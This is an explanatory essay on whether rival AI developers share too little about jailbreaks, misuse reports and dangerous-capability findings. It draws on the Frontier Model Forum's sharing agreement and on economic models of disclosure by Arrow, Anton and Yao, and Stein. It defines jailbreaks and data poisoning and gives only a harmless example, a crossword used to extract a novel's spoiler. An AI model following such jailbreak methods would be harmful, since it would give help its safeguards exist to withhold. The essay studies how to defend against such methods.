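# Sharing dangerous-capability findings between rival AI developers: Arrow's disclosure paradox and the sealed escrow

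## What AI developers find and what they tell each other

Companies that develop large AI models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, test them for ways people could misuse them and for abilities that could do serious harm. Much of what they learn applies to other companies' models too, because the models are similar, the same people try to abuse them, and an ability found in one company's best model tends to appear in a competitor's before long. So a weakness that one developer has found and fixed may remain unnoticed in a rival's model, and the rival could fix it too if someone told them.

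Since the early 1960s, economists have studied how a party that holds information decides whether to share it with another that could use it. AI developers face this decision while competing for the same customers, and some of the information is dangerous in itself. Here, a finding is any result about a model's weaknesses, misuse or dangerous abilities that another developer could use. The discloser is the developer that holds a finding, and the recipient is the developer that would receive it. Most large developers could be either at different times.

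### Three kinds of finding

A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. For example, suppose the publisher of a detective novel sets up a chatbot to discuss the book without spoiling it. A reader might get the murderer's name by asking for a crossword about the last chapter. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, but a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, which makes it far more serious. A rival developer wants to know about either kind because it can quickly try the technique on its own model and, if it works, train the model against it or add a filter.

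A misuse report is information about who is abusing a model and how. A mild one might describe forty accounts, all opened in one week with the same payment card, that are writing fake reviews for a chain of restaurants. Real cases can be much more serious. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Chris Meserole (2026) described fairly unskilled criminals who use AI to develop and sell ransomware, and state-linked groups that use AI agents at several stages of a cyberattack. These reports are useful to rivals because a customer banned by one firm can open an account with another within minutes, and the second firm won't know what to look for unless the first has told it.

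A dangerous-capability finding is evidence that a model can do something that could cause large-scale harm, or a method that brings out such an ability. As a harmless illustration, suppose a developer discovers that a model that repeatedly fails a training exercise for network defenders passes when allowed to take notes between steps. A rival that hears of this learns that its own tests may not bring out everything its model can do, and that the model may have an ability the rival had ruled out.

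On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at the two firms, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The firms judged that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They are also strengthening their models' safeguards to prevent anyone from using them to develop new attacks of this sort, and a third developer with an equally able model would presumably want to do the same. The statement does not specify whether either firm showed the other its method. What developers share varies with the finding. Before publishing other, less sensitive cryptographic results in July 2026, Anthropic sent advance copies to the government and to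 industry partners, according to its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main channel between developers is an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, signed in March 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and these six were still its only members in mid-2026. The Forum is small, with an operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year and a board of one officer from each firm, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

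Sharing under the agreement is voluntary, and the Forum restricted it to members when it announced the arrangement in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three categories:

- *Vulnerabilities*: flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in the material a model learns from.
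- *Threats*: attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, with information about the likely attackers and their methods.
- *Capabilities of concern*: abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, or a model acting autonomously.

These categories nearly match the three kinds of finding, but the second is defined in terms of attacks on models, whereas many misuse reports concern paying customers who use a model to attack somebody else. A swindler who signs up in the ordinary way and asks for help with scam letters has not obviously gained unauthorised access to anything. The Forum may well interpret this definition broadly, since it was already passing along word of OpenAI's threat reports before the agreement existed. In the same period it notified researchers at other firms about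 several jailbreaks that Anthropic was making public. In both cases the developer had chosen to publish anyway, so it lost little by telling rivals.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from May, lists nine ways a recipient may use a finding. They include improving threat detection, testing models, repairing safeguards, and generating training data to close known safety gaps. Nearly all of them carry a limiting phrase such as "for safety and security purposes only". These contractual limits address the worry that a rival will use what it hears for its own gain, but they depend on the recipient keeping its word, because the recipient does the work internally and the brief does not describe how a discloser would notice a breach. This matters little for a jailbreak, since the main legitimate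 use of knowing about one is to block it, but it matters a good deal for a method that brings out a dangerous ability, since the same method may also make a model better at things customers pay for.

The Frontier Model Forum's fullest account of what its members have exchanged is the *Progress Update* it released on February 16, 2026. The update reported that members had "successfully shared" the kinds of information the agreement covers, ranging from "security vulnerabilities and jailbreak repositories" (collections of working jailbreaks) to "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test sets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. These examples are all defensive, and the update includes no concrete instance of a shared dangerous-capability finding, though members may have shared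 some without disclosing it.

Developers also receive findings from government testers and from outside researchers under bug-bounty programmes that often impose secrecy. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a trial, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Unlike the Forum's agreement, none of these channels is a standing arrangement among competitors.

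### No published figures

Nobody outside the Forum can say how much its members share. The annual report has a page on information sharing but gives no counts. The progress update gives no numbers either, nor does the May brief, in which the Forum called the first year "promising" and reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Meserole, the Forum's executive director, gave Congress no numbers in June. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a list that runs through July 2026, includes no statistical report on information sharing.

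It is therefore hard to be confident either that the channel works well or that AI developers share too little. The first claim comes from an organisation whose board consists of the firms in question, and outsiders cannot check it. The second is a prediction based on economic theory and the firms' evident reasons to compete. No measurements support it, and it could be wrong.

Counting the findings that members share would not show whether they share the important ones, since a member could send a thousand trivial jailbreaks and keep back the one that matters. Meserole reasonably urged that channels favour "signal rather than volume". An outsider would need to know how many useful findings members held and did not pass on. Failing that, it would help to know the delay between discovery and notice, and the proportion of notices that led a recipient to change something. The firms could collect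 such figures and publish them in aggregate without revealing any technique, but as far as the public record shows, they have not done so.

### The exchange about copied models

One case of sharing became public in some detail. On April 6, 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three firms were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a more expensive one so that it gains the expensive model's abilities, as the Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains. It is adversarial when done against the wishes of the expensive model's owner. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to The Star's reprint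 of the report, *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026).

The safety argument for this exchange is genuine. Meserole told Congress that distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards. If the copier then releases the student model openly, anyone can use those abilities without those safeguards.

But sharing the information also protects the developers' own property. According to the Star's reprint, US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee in the same month that people largely accept training on a model's outputs as long as the researchers are not trying to build a commercial competitor. This norm is based on commercial competition, so it rules out a harmless copy that undercuts the original on price but may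 permit a hazardous one built for academic study.

So this was about the easiest case for cooperation that one could design. The copiers lose, and they are not party to the sharing. Each developer that shares gains when the others catch a copier, because a cheap imitation of Claude takes customers from GPT and Gemini as well. A warning about suspicious accounts also gives its recipient little to use against the discloser. The episode does show that the Forum's legal and technical arrangements work and that fierce competitors will use them when their interests align. But it provides very little evidence about whether they would share findings that benefit the recipient and not the discloser, which include most jailbreaks and dangerous-capability findings.

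Cooperation among the same three firms seems to have widened since. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs said joint safety work had been under way for several weeks by mid-September. It also mentions a Senate bill that would loosen antitrust law slightly so that firms could exchange data about cyberattacks, biological threats and spying by China. The chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the big American firms of forming a "cartel", as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Neither Cohere nor DeepSeek, the Chinese company that OpenAI accuses of copying, is a member of the Forum, although DeepSeek's models need safeguards as much as anyone's. The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing with other frontier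 developers, and in May it was still working on this.

### What would count as sharing too little

Developers are sometimes right not to share a finding. Under-sharing occurs when a finding isn't shared even though sharing it would do more good than harm, counting the effects on everyone. The good is the attacks that the recipient would prevent, and the harm is the risk that the finding leaks or that the recipient misuses it.

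Some made-up numbers help. Suppose that passing on a jailbreak would spare the public harm worth 10, and would add a risk of leaks worth 2. Suppose also that the discloser would lose business worth 3, because the recipient's model would now be as safe as its own. The recipient picks up that business, so the 3 drops out of the total and the transfer does a net good of 8. The discloser sees things differently. It bears the loss of 3 and collects hardly any of the 10. If it therefore keeps the jailbreak to itself, that is under-sharing. Now raise the risk of leaks from 2 to 12. The transfer does more harm than good, and the discloser does right to keep quiet, even if its motives are purely commercial. (One complication: if firms expect to lose business whenever they share, they may put less effort into looking for findings at all, and that loss does not cancel out.)

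The risk of leaks is an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The Forum takes this risk seriously, and in March 2025 it proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: those for the public, those for trusted experts only, and those that stay inside the firm. The definition of under-sharing should also include timing. A warning that arrives six months late counts as six months of under-sharing, but withholding what the recipient already knows does no harm. In the case of the cryptographic discoveries, Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping their exact discovery timelines secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether one firm knew well before the other or whether telling each other sooner would have helped.

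Even the size of the benefit is hard to measure. In *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, the Frontier Model Forum warned that without a common method, organisations may rate the same jailbreak differently and spend their effort on less serious ones. Its framework scores a jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks that ability covers, how easy the jailbreak is to deploy, and how easy it is to discover. This first version covers only hacking. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is accepting public comment until December 21, 2026.

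The Forum's May brief also lists three fears that discourage firms from sharing: "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability". Only the second depends on the recipient being a rival, and an argument that the economist Kenneth Arrow made in 1962 seems to fit it. Arrow argued that a buyer cannot value information before seeing it and need not pay for it afterwards. Does this problem explain why AI developers might share too few of their findings with one another? And would they share more through a tamper-proof hardware intermediary, which could examine a finding on the recipient's behalf and delete it if the two sides reached no agreement?

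## Arrow's disclosure paradox, premise by premise

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) asked whether competitive markets put enough effort into research and concluded that they do not. The disclosure paradox takes up a few sentences of that chapter, where he considered what happens when somebody tries to sell information.

Arrow used "information" to mean, roughly, any observation that would change people's estimates of how uncertain things will turn out. Research produces such observations, and so does ordinary business, since a firm learns about demand in its field by trading there. AI developers learn in both ways. They usually have to search for a universal jailbreak, but they learn who is abusing a model by running the service.

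### Resale and valuation

Arrow described two separate obstacles to selling information, one of which is resale. Suppose a baker sells a competitor the recipe for a bread that never goes stale. The buyer can copy the recipe for free and sell it to a third baker, who can sell it to a fourth, and soon it is worth almost nothing. A single buyer can therefore end the seller's monopoly. Arrow argued that without special legal protection, the owner can keep a monopoly only by using the information himself. This is wasteful for society, and it may not benefit the owner much either, because others might make better use of the information.

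The other obstacle is valuation. Arrow wrote that the value of information to a purchaser "is not known until he has the information", and by then he has acquired it for nothing. The second baker won't pay for a recipe he hasn't read, but once he has read it, he can use it without paying.

Either obstacle can exist without the other. If there were only two bakers in the world, resale would not matter, but the second would still refuse to pay for a recipe unseen. With more bakers, a buyer who could judge the recipe by tasting the bread would know its value, but could still resell it. Only a handful of firms build the most capable AI models, so literal resale is a minor worry. A tamper-proof intermediary might remove the other obstacle, valuation.

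Arrow suggested that a buyer who cannot inspect information before buying it may go by the average value of similar information in the past. If nine out of ten earlier tips were worthless and the tenth was worth 100, that buyer would offer 10 for any tip. People with worthless tips would gladly accept, and the person with the good one might well refuse. Arrow did not draw this last conclusion, but it follows easily from his suggestion. The same problem can arise when a recipient is deciding how much attention to give a finding. A safety team whose last fifty notices were trivial is unlikely to treat the fifty-first as urgent. The Frontier Model Forum's rating framework for jailbreaks should help, because it sorts findings into narrower classes, and the average of a narrow class is a better guide.

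### Free distribution and central decisions

People who cite the paradox usually leave out two remarks that Arrow made in the same pages. He pointed out that an owner's difficulty in keeping control of information is an advantage once the information exists, provided that passing it on costs nothing. Once somebody has invented a recipe, it is best for everyone else if all bakers get it free. But a baker who foresees this may not bother to invent anything. Arrow's main point was only that a market for information is hard to create "if one should be desired for any reason".

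It isn't obvious that anyone should desire one for jailbreaks. The public would be best off if a jailbreak reached every developer and no attackers, and the finder's lack of payment would matter only if it discouraged the next search. Arrow's ideal was unlimited free distribution, but he was writing about information that does no damage by spreading. Attackers can use a jailbreak, or a method that brings out a dangerous ability, so that ideal is wrong here, and such findings should reach only the developers who can act on them.

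Arrow also saw "a strong case for centralized decision making" when information costs something to transmit, because its buyers should pay that cost but can't judge in advance whether it is worth paying. By the end of the chapter he had concluded that the government or some other non-profit body needs to finance research, so he did not see a better way of selling information as the main remedy. He also mentioned research institutes funded by industries, which the Forum somewhat resembles.

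### The argument in five steps

Later writers drew a tighter argument out of these pages:

1. The holder of the information wants payment for it.
2. A buyer must see the information before it can value it.
3. Seeing the information is enough to use it.
4. After disclosure, the holder has no right that it can enforce.
5. So the holder withholds the information.

The five steps are a fair statement of what people now mean by the paradox, but Arrow's own argument differed somewhat. He concluded that owners would keep information to themselves because buyers could resell it. From the valuation problem, he concluded only that buyers would choose badly and buy too little.

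Arrow often shares credit for the paradox with the economist Richard Nelson. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025), the main paper on the sealed escrow, traces the dilemma both to Arrow and to Nelson's 1959 paper on the economics of basic research. Judging by *Apresentação* (Albuquerque, 2008), an introduction to a Brazilian reprint, Nelson mainly argued that private firms would spend too little on basic research because so much of the benefit goes to others. He recommended public funding, university research and cooperation between firms. His argument concerns whether anyone looks for a finding in the first place. Even if firms could exchange findings in perfect safety, they might not look hard enough for those that mostly benefit the public.

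In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) wrote that he and Arrow had looked at research largely through the theory of market failure. He had come to think it simplistic to explain universities and public laboratories merely as responses to market failure. AI developers might likewise exchange findings for reasons that have little to do with buying and selling.

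The danger in steps 2 to 4 is expropriation, which means the recipient uses disclosed information for its own gain without paying or reciprocating. In Stephenson and colleagues' model, the buyer keeps whatever the seller has shown it and pays nothing. Expropriation differs from theft because the holder hands the information over willingly, and from a leak because the recipient may keep the information from everyone else. The discloser may even welcome it. A recipient that reads about a jailbreak, blocks it, wins customers with its safer model and gives nothing back has expropriated the finding, even if the discloser sent it so that the recipient would block the jailbreak.

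### Seeing before valuing

Suppose a developer finds a universal jailbreak, repairs its own model, and then discovers that the technique also works on a rival's model. The rival doesn't know this. Does Arrow's argument explain why the developer might keep quiet? The premise about payment is covered after the others.

The legal scholar Michael Burstein thinks that people overstate the paradox. Techdirt's *Research Shows* (2012) highlighted his central point, that information usually has many parts and the holder can often control who gets which. *Exchanging Information Without Intellectual Property* (Burstein 2012) concluded that patents and copyright are just one of many options firms have for trading information safely, along with contracts and shared norms. Technology Liberation Front (2012) summarised his examples from the drug and biotechnology industries, where firms disclose in stages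 and build trust, with only a small role for intellectual property law.

A jailbreak has at least two parts: what it achieves and how it works. The discloser could report that the technique drew forbidden answers from the rival's own model on 46 of 50 test requests, and enclose the answers. The rival would then know most of what it needs to judge how serious the problem is, but would not have the technique.

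There is a catch, however. If the discloser ran those tests on the rival's ordinary public service, the rival's computers handled every attempt. A rival that keeps records could search them for the enclosed answers and read the technique there. So demonstrating the jailbreak may amount to disclosing it. (This doesn't arise with a model that anyone can download, because the discloser can run the tests on its own machines.)

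The rival also can't tell from a report of results whether the jailbreak is new to it. Its testers may have already found the same technique and started fixing the flaw, in which case the disclosure is worth very little to them, but they can be sure only by seeing the technique. The discloser can't tell either, unless the rival makes a disclosure of its own by revealing what it already knows.

For some findings, reporting only the result still reveals a lot. Arrow gave the example of a metal that turns out to resist high heat. An inventor who hears of this and tests chemically related metals is already using the discovery. Similarly, a developer that learns a rival's model has passed a hacking test it used to fail knows that the ability is within reach, and may work out the method on its own within weeks. A dangerous-capability finding is therefore harder to split into a safe part and a sensitive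 part than a jailbreak is.

### Seeing and using

Many inventions are hard to use even after you have seen how they work. A chemist who reads the formula of a drug still needs a factory, trials and practical know-how that the inventor never wrote down. Companies learn much from the start-ups they invest in only if they already have strong research departments of their own, according to a Knowledge at Wharton article on research by the management scholars Gary Dushnitsky and Michael Lenox. This difficulty protects the inventor, because a buyer who needs help has a reason to keep paying.

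The gap nearly disappears when one large AI developer shows another a jailbreak. The recipient already has everything it needs to test and block the technique, and can start the same day without asking the discloser anything. The discloser might hold back something useful, such as a large set of variants that would help the recipient block the whole family of attacks instead of one example. Even so, the third step in the argument fits this case better than it fits most of the inventions economists had in mind.

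### Rights after disclosure

Arrow said his paradox would disappear if the seller could keep property rights in the use of the information. He doubted the law could ever fully provide them, because using information tends to reveal it, employees carry it between firms, and it is very hard to define one item of information sharply enough to tell it apart from similar ones.

Patents are the conventional answer, but they are a bad way to protect a jailbreak because patent offices publish them. Trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements are more promising. Hrdy, a law professor, quotes the US Supreme Court's reasoning in *Kewanee v. Bicron* (1974) that without trade-secret law, firms would "hoard rather than disseminate knowledge". She also reports Burstein's reply that firms would do some of this sharing anyway under contracts. Either way, a discloser has some rights, and the Forum's agreement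 is itself a contract that limits use.

A breach is hard to prove. As Stephenson and colleagues point out, the injured firm has to notice the misuse, gather evidence, sue and demonstrate harm, and in principle it would have to watch every use the other side might make of the information. Anton and Yao (2002) add in *The Sale of Ideas* that a court may be unable to tell who gave what to whom, especially if the buyer could plausibly have developed the idea itself. A firm that was told about a jailbreak could easily claim to have found it without help, because its own testers are constantly trying to break its model. The discloser would also struggle to show harm, since its complaint would be that a competitor had made its product safer without paying.

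So the fourth step is too strong, but it is nearly true for payment. Contracts are probably better at stopping a recipient from publishing the technique, since publication is easier to notice than private use.

### Payment without a property right

The economists James Anton and Dennis Yao accepted almost all of Arrow's argument but showed that its conclusion doesn't follow. In the model in their 1994 paper, *Expropriation and inventions*, an inventor with no property rights privately tells a firm everything before there is any contract. The firm could take the invention without paying, but it pays because the inventor can still sell to the firm's competitor.

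Suppose the invention earns a firm 100 if nobody else has it, and 30 if a competitor has it too. The inventor reveals it to the first firm, which now expects 100. If the inventor then sells it to the competitor too, the first firm's profit drops to 30, so the first firm would pay up to 70 to prevent the sale. The competitor would earn only 30, so it would pay at most 30. (It can avoid buying blind by agreeing to pay only out of any profits the invention brings.) The first firm can therefore outbid it by offering, say, 31.

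The offer should pay the inventor the 31 only if the firm's profits are at the monopoly level, and nothing if they fall to the duopoly level. An inventor who took the deal and then also sold to the competitor would give up 31 to gain at most 30. So the inventor keeps quiet and collects 31, and the firm keeps 69.

More generally, let M be the profit of a firm that alone has the invention, and D the profit of each firm when both have it. The first firm loses M − D if its competitor finds out, and the competitor gains D. The first firm can therefore afford to buy the inventor's silence, for a little over D, whenever M − D > D, that is, when M > 2D. This is usually so, because competition lowers prices and the two firms together earn less than one would alone. If competition is so fierce that D is zero, the competitor would offer nothing, and the inventor can expect no gain from carrying out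 the threat.

To get paid for a jailbreak in this way, a developer would have to reveal the technique to its rival and then threaten to tell somebody else. If it threatened to tell a third developer, it would be threatening to make a third model safer, and the rival would be paying to keep that developer's users exposed. If it threatened to tell the public, the rival might pay a great deal, but demanding money under threat of publishing an attack is extortion. Anton and Yao themselves put the word "blackmail" in quotation marks when they looked back on the model. The word is a joke when applied to an inventor who offers a gadget to two manufacturers, which is ordinary business, but it would be accurate for a jailbreak. No responsible developer could use the threat, and one that tried would probably never receive another finding.

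Anton and Yao then studied a gentler approach, in which the seller reveals part of an idea to everyone and sells the rest. Two firms are each trying to develop a product, and the seller's know-how would raise a firm's chance of success. A firm that succeeds alone earns a profit, but if both succeed, competition eliminates the profit. Suppose each firm has a 20% chance on its own, the full know-how would raise this to 80%, and succeeding alone is worth 100. The seller publicly discloses enough to raise each firm's chance to 50%, and the firms bid for the rest.

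The firm that wins the bidding succeeds alone with a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, so it expects to earn 40 before paying the seller. The firm that loses succeeds alone with a probability of 0.5 × 0.2, so it expects to earn 10. Winning is therefore worth 30 more than losing, and competition pushes bids up to about 30. If the firms had known the idea's full value without any disclosure, winning would have been worth 64 and losing 4, and the seller could have got 60. In general, if k is the chance of success with the full know-how and r the chance with only the disclosed part, the gap is k(1 − r) − r(1 − k) = k − r, so the seller is paid only for what the undisclosed part adds to the chance of success.

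To convince bidders that it is holding something back, the seller has to put some of its own money at risk. It accepts a contract under which it is paid well if the winning firm earns the profit and forfeits a bond if the firm doesn't. This contract appeals more to a seller with something in reserve, because one that had already shown everything would face worse odds. Anton and Yao found that the smaller the bond, the more the seller must disclose to be convincing, and the less it earns. With no bond, in their main case, partial disclosure stops working, because sellers with less to offer can imitate those with more.

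A developer could try this with a jailbreak by showing how it works for one type of request and withholding the general version. This would be risky, since a competent recipient may work out the rest from the part it has seen. A more fundamental problem with both this approach and the 1994 model is that the buyer pays to be the only one with the information, when for public safety every developer whose model is vulnerable should have it.

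A later model by Anton and Yao, in *Little patents and big secrets* (2004), is less encouraging. Innovators with limited legal protection must decide how much to reveal. The model has an equilibrium in which competitors don't imitate small inventions, while innovators protect large ones mainly through secrecy. If AI developers behave similarly, they will share minor findings freely and withhold the most important ones.

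### Evidence from start-ups

Withholding is hard to measure directly because researchers can't observe a secret that was never told. They can instead look at which deals take place. Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, studied corporate venture capital, which is money that established companies invest in start-ups. The company generally won't invest until the founder explains the invention, and a company that makes similar products is well placed to copy it.

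The study covered 1,646 young ventures funded during the 1990s. Ventures were less likely to take money from a corporation if their invention was aimed at its industry and legal protection for inventions was weak, but more likely to if protection was strong. According to Knowledge at Wharton, an earlier version of the study, with a matched sample of 258 ventures and 74 corporate investors, found that deals were less likely when the two sides' products were potential substitutes and more likely when they were complements.

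The reversal is persuasive because, if corporations simply disliked funding ventures in their own industry, strong legal protection should not have made them prefer it. Fear of copying explains both results. The evidence isn't conclusive, because industries with strong protection, such as pharmaceuticals, differ from software in many other ways. The sample also leaves out ventures that kept their inventions so secret that nobody funded them.

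Rival AI developers work in the same industry and have weak legal protection for what they find, the combination that produced the fewest deals in the study relative to what one would expect. However, a founder whose invention is copied may lose the whole business, whereas a developer whose jailbreak is copied still has a repaired model and loses at most the advantage of being the only one with a repair. The study is therefore weaker evidence about jailbreaks than about methods that make a model more capable.

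### Whether the discloser wants payment

The argument's first premise is that the holder wants payment, and for a jailbreak this is the weakest of the five. A developer may want only that its rival fix the problem. Its staff may care about what attackers would do with the rival's model, and it may expect a disaster involving any large model to bring regulation and public anger on every developer. Anthropic made several of its jailbreaks public, which a firm that meant to sell them would hardly have done.

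For a developer like this, most of the paradox disappears. The developer sends the jailbreak so that the recipient can use it immediately, without permission or payment, so what economists call expropriation is the outcome it wants. If the developer still keeps quiet, it must have another reason, such as a fear of leaks or a wish to keep its own product the safer one.

In the earlier made-up example, disclosure does a net good of 8 and the discloser loses 3 in business. A developer that cared only about its sales would want at least 3 in return. One that gave the net good more than three-eighths of its full weight would send the jailbreak for nothing. That is a fairly high bar for a company with shareholders, but not an absurd one, and it falls quickly if the competitive loss is smaller.

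That competitive loss can also bring payment back into the argument. Suppose the recipient would gain the 3 in business and avoid a scandal that would have cost it 2. It would pay up to 5, so a price of 4 would leave both firms better off. But the recipient can't tell that the jailbreak is worth 4 until it has seen it, and it need not pay afterwards, so Arrow's problem returns in full. A more accurate first step would be that the holder wants enough in return to cover its losses from disclosure. This is true of only some developers and some findings.

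This premise is most likely to hold for methods that bring out a dangerous ability, since these may also have commercial uses. A recipient that took such a method for its own use would gain a better product as well as a better safety test, and the discloser would lose a lead it had paid to build. The discloser would then be in much the same position as Arrow's inventor.

Even so, these firms seem unlikely to pay each other in money. A rival's own findings are the most useful thing a developer could get from it, and the developer will get them only if the rival has some worth sending and expects to need more findings from the developer in return.

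## Reciprocity: when competitors share without protection

Firms sometimes give a competitor useful information for free because they hope to get some in return. In 2008 the economist Jeremy Stein published a model of such exchanges without contracts, payments or property rights, so firms in the model share only because they hope for a reply. *When Goliath Shares with David* (Ganglmair and Holcomb, 2026) adapts the model to firms that start out unequal.

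### A conversation between two firms

Firms A and B compete. A has an idea that would lower either firm's costs, and it can tell B or keep quiet. If A tells, B has a probability p of thinking of an idea that builds on the first. B can then tell A or keep quiet, and they take turns until one of them has no new idea or keeps its idea to itself.

Each idea is worth less than the one before. The value of holding n ideas is v(n) = 1 − βⁿ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.8, the first idea is worth 0.2, the second 0.16 and the third 0.128. The total value never exceeds 1 for any β. The closer β is to 1, the more slowly the value of new ideas declines.

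A firm's payoff has two parts:

(1 − θ) × v(own ideas) + θ × [v(own ideas) − v(rival's ideas)]

The second part is zero if the firm isn't ahead. The degree of competition, θ, is the weight of being ahead of the rival in the firm's payoff. One can picture θ as the fraction of customers that both firms compete for. Each firm has its other customers to itself and profits from every idea there. Among the contested customers, a price war wipes out a firm's profit unless its costs are lower than the rival's.

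Stein showed that honest conversation depends on B being unable to have the second idea without hearing the first. If each firm would have its next idea anyway, A can tell B nonsense, and B will still report its own ideas in good faith because it won't discover the deception until the conversation is over. A loses nothing and gains a lead. B can reason the same way, so neither firm has a reason to be honest.

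Misuse reports fit this assumption fairly well. Suppose the developer that spotted the forty fake-review accounts passes on the payment card details. The recipient searches its own records and finds another dozen accounts, along with an email address the first developer had never seen. It could hardly have found that address without the tip. Jailbreaks fit less well. A recipient might send back a variant that defeats the discloser's fix, which it could do only after seeing the original, but its testers also find plenty of jailbreaks on their own.

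### When the conversation continues

Suppose it is A's turn. A has t ideas, and B has all of them except the latest. If A keeps quiet, the conversation ends and A gets

(1 − θ)(1 − βᵗ) + θ(βᵗ⁻¹ − βᵗ).

If A shares, and both firms then go on sharing until one draws a blank, they finish with the same number of ideas and neither earns anything from being ahead. There is a probability 1 − p that no further idea comes, p(1 − p) that exactly one does, and so on. Adding up these cases, A expects

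(1 − θ)[1 − (1 − p)βᵗ / (1 − pβ)].

The difference between the two payoffs is a gain set against a loss. By sharing, A gains (1 − θ)βᵗp(1 − β) / (1 − pβ) from the ideas still to come, and it loses θβᵗ⁻¹(1 − β), the profit from being one idea ahead. Dividing both by βᵗ⁻¹(1 − β) and multiplying by 1 − pβ shows that sharing pays when (1 − θ)pβ ≥ θ(1 − pβ). The term θpβ cancels, which leaves

pβ ≥ θ.

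So a firm keeps talking if a reply is likely, later ideas hold their value and being ahead doesn't matter too much. How long the conversation has lasted makes no difference, because later ideas and the lead a firm would get by hiding one both lose value. With p = 0.9 and β = 0.8, the limit on θ is 0.72, so firms would keep talking even if they were competing for seven in ten of their customers. If p falls to 0.5, the limit drops to 0.40.

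This condition applies only to a firm that expects its rival to share in return. If A thinks B will keep quiet whatever happens, sharing only gives away A's lead. Mutual silence is therefore always an equilibrium too, and two firms can get stuck in it even when both would gain from sharing.

### The leader's first move

Things change when A starts with k ideas and B with none. To open the conversation, A must now hand over all k ideas in the hope of getting one back. If it keeps quiet, it earns 1 − βᵏ, because it is ahead everywhere and profits from contested and uncontested customers alike. If it speaks, it expects (1 − θ)[1 − (1 − p)βᵏ / (1 − pβ)]. Speaking pays only if

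θ ≤ (1 − β)pβᵏ / [(1 − βp) − (1 − p)βᵏ].

When k is 1, this reduces to the earlier condition. As k grows, the limit falls quickly. With p = 0.9 and β = 0.8 again:

| Leader's head start, in ideas | Highest θ at which it will start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.19 |

Suppose half the customers are contested, with all payoffs multiplied by 100 for readability. A firm that is one idea ahead gets 20 by keeping quiet and expects 36 from speaking, so it speaks. A firm that is three ideas ahead gets 49 by keeping quiet and expects only 41 from speaking, so it keeps quiet. A clear leader therefore stays silent where near-equals would talk, although it would continue a conversation that had already begun.

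Ganglmair and Holcomb proved that if B also starts with some ideas, only the difference between what A and B know matters. Their proof assumes that A already knows everything B knows. Two AI developers are more likely to have each found something the other missed, which makes a swap easier than these figures suggest.

The number k can also describe how far a single idea has developed. Stein considered a row of firms in which, after two neighbours finish a conversation, one of them decides whether to start another with the next firm. The better the idea has become, the more that firm would give away. In one of his examples, a firm passes on an idea that has been through six steps but not one that has been through seven. Crude ideas therefore spread widely, while the best ones stay with the few firms that developed them. Similarly, the more the Frontier Model Forum's members have pooled, the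 more they would hand over to a newcomer, though the Forum may have ordinary reasons for taking months to arrange sharing with outside developers.

### Laboratory tests

In *Expectations of Reciprocity when Competitors Share Information* (Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung, 2019), 100 students at the University of Texas at Dallas played Stein's game for money. The students acted as fund managers with investment ideas. They played in anonymous pairs and changed partners after every conversation. Before each decision, they said how likely they thought the other player was to share in return. In all four treatments θ was 3/8 and β was 3/4, but each player's chance of having a new idea was either 90% or 50%.

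When both players had a 90% chance, 89% of first movers shared. The figure was 81% when only the partner had the high chance, 63% when only the first mover had it, and 59% when neither did. So people share more with a partner who is likely to have something to send back, as Stein's model implies. Their opinion of the partner's intentions mattered even more. A rise of 10 percentage points in the stated likelihood that the partner would share went with a rise of 5.6 points in sharing, whereas the same rise in the partner's chance of having an idea added only 3.5. (The comparison isn't quite fair. The experimenters set the chances, but the students supplied the opinions, and a student who had already decided to share may have reported a rosy view of the partner to match.)

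Students whose partner had once cut off a conversation were about 8 percentage points less likely to start a later one with a different partner.

Ganglmair and Holcomb used the same game to test the effect of a head start, with 118 students in five treatments, one carried over from the earlier experiment. Every player had a 90% chance of a new idea, and at these settings a leader should start the conversation only if its lead is no more than 2.67 ideas. To separate the size of the lead from the number of ideas, they gave the leader three ideas and varied how many the partner had. The share of leaders who started was 94.7% when the partner had two ideas and 64.4% when the partner had none. About 79% of leaders with two ideas started whether the partner had one idea or none, so a lead of two, which is below the threshold, made no difference.

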